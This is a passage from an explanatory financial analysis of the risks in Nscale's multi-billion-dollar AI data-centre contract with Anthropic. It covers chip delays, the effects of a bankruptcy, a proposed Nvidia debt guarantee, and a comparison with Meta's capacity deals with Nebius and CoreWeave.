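If the building were ready but the chips came a year late, Nscale would wait a year for $7.5 billion of payments while owing interest on the building and power plant. At the Monarch plan's prices, the chips account for about $16 billion of the $30 billion. If Nscale borrowed for them only when they arrived, it would owe interest on the other $14 billion, or about $1.1 billion a year at 8%. That is less than half of the $2.4 billion it would lose if the chips were installed and the power plant were late.

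A partial delay would cost less, because Nscale could pay interest with Anthropic's payments for the working machines while it waited for the rest.

The delay would also make the contract less attractive to Anthropic. If each block keeps its full six-year term, Anthropic would be paying the 2026 price for Vera Rubin chips until 2034 or 2035, and newer chips would be available for more of that term. If the market price of this capacity fell by 20% during the delay, Anthropic would be paying about $1.5 billion a year more than the market price. It could demand a discount by threatening to use its right to leave, and Nscale would have to agree unless it had a better offer.

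Late chips would probably affect other suppliers too. Meta's new capacity from Nebius and CoreWeave uses the same generation of chips, so Anthropic would be looking for replacements at the same time as Meta and many others. A financing failure at Nscale alone would be easier for Anthropic to handle, because the chips meant for West Virginia could go to another supplier and Anthropic could try to rent them from that supplier.

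### If Nscale fails after the building opens

If Nscale failed after the machines were running, they would not necessarily be shut down. Anthropic's payments would be the lenders' best chance of getting their money back, so after taking over the chips and the contract, the lenders would want to hire a new operator and keep the building open.

Nscale's shareholders would lose the most in this case. The lenders might lose little as long as Anthropic kept paying, and Nvidia would already have been paid for its chips. Anthropic would lose any part of a deposit that Nscale had not yet deducted from Anthropic's bills. In the example above, that would be about $2.25 billion after three years.

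By the same estimates, each week without the building would cost Anthropic $200 million to $300 million in sales and save it about $140 million in rent. The risk is greater because the campus generates its own electricity. If Nscale stopped paying for gas or maintenance, a new operator could not simply switch the building to the public grid.

A supplier in an American bankruptcy can reject contracts, just as a customer can. If computing prices had risen, the supplier would have a reason to reject Anthropic's contract, because someone else might pay much more for the machines. If it did, Anthropic would have a claim for damages but would have to rent new capacity at the higher price.

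### The guarantee Nvidia discussed

In late October The Information reported that Nvidia was in talks to guarantee billions of dollars of debt for the Anthropic building. Bloomberg confirmed the talks and said the support would help pay for the campus's construction and electricity.

The proposal was for a residual value guarantee, in which a guarantor promises lenders that an asset will be worth at least a certain amount. Dina explains that if Nscale failed to make its construction payments, Nvidia would temporarily take over the site and help find a buyer and a new tenant.

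Suppose lenders had provided $8 billion for the building when Nscale stopped paying, and Nvidia had guaranteed a value of $7 billion. If the unfinished site sold for $5 billion, Nvidia would pay the lenders $2 billion, leaving them with a $1 billion loss. If it sold for $7 billion or more, Nvidia would pay nothing.

A promise to rent unsold capacity, like the one Meta gave Nebius, protects lenders if a finished data centre has too few customers, but not if the supplier never finishes building it. Nscale already has a customer for all six years and needs help with the period before that customer starts paying, so a guarantee of the building's value suits it better.

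The guarantee could cover much of the funding gap. Everything except the chips would cost $8.2 billion at the Monarch plan's prices. If Nscale could borrow all of that with Nvidia's support, plus $19 billion against Anthropic's payments, it would have about $27 billion. It would still need at least $3 billion from shareholders or other investors, a more realistic amount for a company worth less than $20 billion.

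### After Huang's departure

Nvidia and Nscale do not appear to have signed the guarantee. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November, the day Nscale filed its updated prospectus. A week later Patience wrote that Nscale had not yet found financing for the Anthropic contract, and according to the reports of 4 December, it still had to raise $30 billion or more.

Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said in November that the company's support for neoclouds would be "disciplined and selective". According to Patience, Nvidia's commitments would apply only once a neocloud had its own financing and running capacity. A guarantee that starts only when capacity is running would not protect lenders during construction. If Kress applies this rule to Nscale, Nvidia cannot give the guarantee in the form reported in October.

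Nvidia could still help in other ways. It committed $2 billion of the $3.36 billion in convertible financing that Nscale agreed in September, twice the amount in Nscale's first filing. The last $1 billion was due in mid-November, just as Huang left, and it is unclear whether Nvidia has paid it. The Information reported that venture investors and founders now expect Nvidia to make fewer deals, and it named Nscale as one of the companies that depend on Nvidia's investments.

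### Does Nvidia finance its own sales?

Critics argue that a chip supplier that funds its customers is partly paying for its own sales. Nvidia invests in Nscale, Nscale buys Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia reports the purchase as revenue. Demand then looks stronger than it would if Nscale had to persuade independent lenders to finance the purchase. Telecommunications equipment makers such as Lucent lent heavily to their customers in the late 1990s and lost billions when many of those customers failed.

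Nvidia's incentives differ from a bank's. The Anthropic building would bring Nvidia about $16 billion in sales, based on Huang's estimate of $35 billion per gigawatt. If Nvidia keeps 70% of that after the cost of making the chips, it would earn about $11 billion, so it could lose an entire $8 billion guarantee and still profit from this project. A bank that earned only interest would need to be much more confident that Nscale would finish the building.

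But Anthropic's payments would come from outside this circle. Anthropic has promised up to $44.6 billion for the capacity and has a large business selling Claude, whereas many of the telecommunications companies had few customers. One investor told The Information that Anthropic's involvement probably explained why Nvidia wanted to keep the project on track. Nvidia may also be a sensible guarantor, since it knows which companies want chips and could find a new tenant faster than a bank.

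The objection is stronger for Nvidia's guarantees as a whole. Nvidia's potential gross exposure under them is $108.5 billion, of which up to $105 billion is for leases at a campus in Ohio for OpenAI, EconoTimes reports. The other $3.5 billion covers land, power and building shells for AI cloud companies, and an $8 billion guarantee for Nscale would more than triple it. A fall in demand for AI could trigger many of these guarantees while Nvidia's sales were also falling.

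### Meta's exposure

Like Anthropic, Meta pays mainly for capacity that a supplier delivers, but its suppliers are further along in building. CoreWeave is adding over 80 megawatts a month in 2026, more than the 55 megawatts that Nscale had at its first five sites in August.

| | Anthropic and Nscale | Meta and Nebius | Meta and CoreWeave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Service due | Late 2027 or first half of 2028 | Early 2027 | Probably December 2026 or 2027 |
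| Sites | One campus | Several | Several |
| Funding | At least $30 billion still to raise | $16–20 billion of capital spending planned for 2026 | $8.5 billion loan backed by Meta contracts |
| Customer's known ways out | Missed financing deadline, late start or poor availability | Unclear | Serious breach, after notice and time to fix it |

CoreWeave has its own money problems. Its unsecured bonds yield about 15%, according to Patience, while it pays about 5.9% on the fixed part of the loan backed by Meta's contracts. The difference shows that lenders trust Meta's payments much more than CoreWeave's business as a whole, so CoreWeave can probably still finance capacity for Meta when it can no longer afford to borrow for other purposes.

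Meta appears to have less freedom to leave than Anthropic does. Anthropic negotiated an exit tied to Nscale's financing, which makes sense because Nscale had not raised the money when it signed. CoreWeave arranged the $8.5 billion loan the day before Meta signed its new order, although most of it probably pays for earlier capacity.

A late delivery would also hurt Meta less. Meta builds most of its own data centres, and its advertising business would keep earning money if a few hundred megawatts of rented capacity arrived late. Its new capacity is spread over several sites, so trouble at one would delay only part of it, whereas all of Anthropic's 460 megawatts depend on one building and one power plant.

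Nebius is harder to assess because Meta's guarantee covers other clusters, so it does little to show whether Nebius can finance the machines reserved for Meta. Those machines are due from early 2027, months before Nscale's first racks, so Nebius will have to show sooner whether it can deliver Vera Rubin chips on time.
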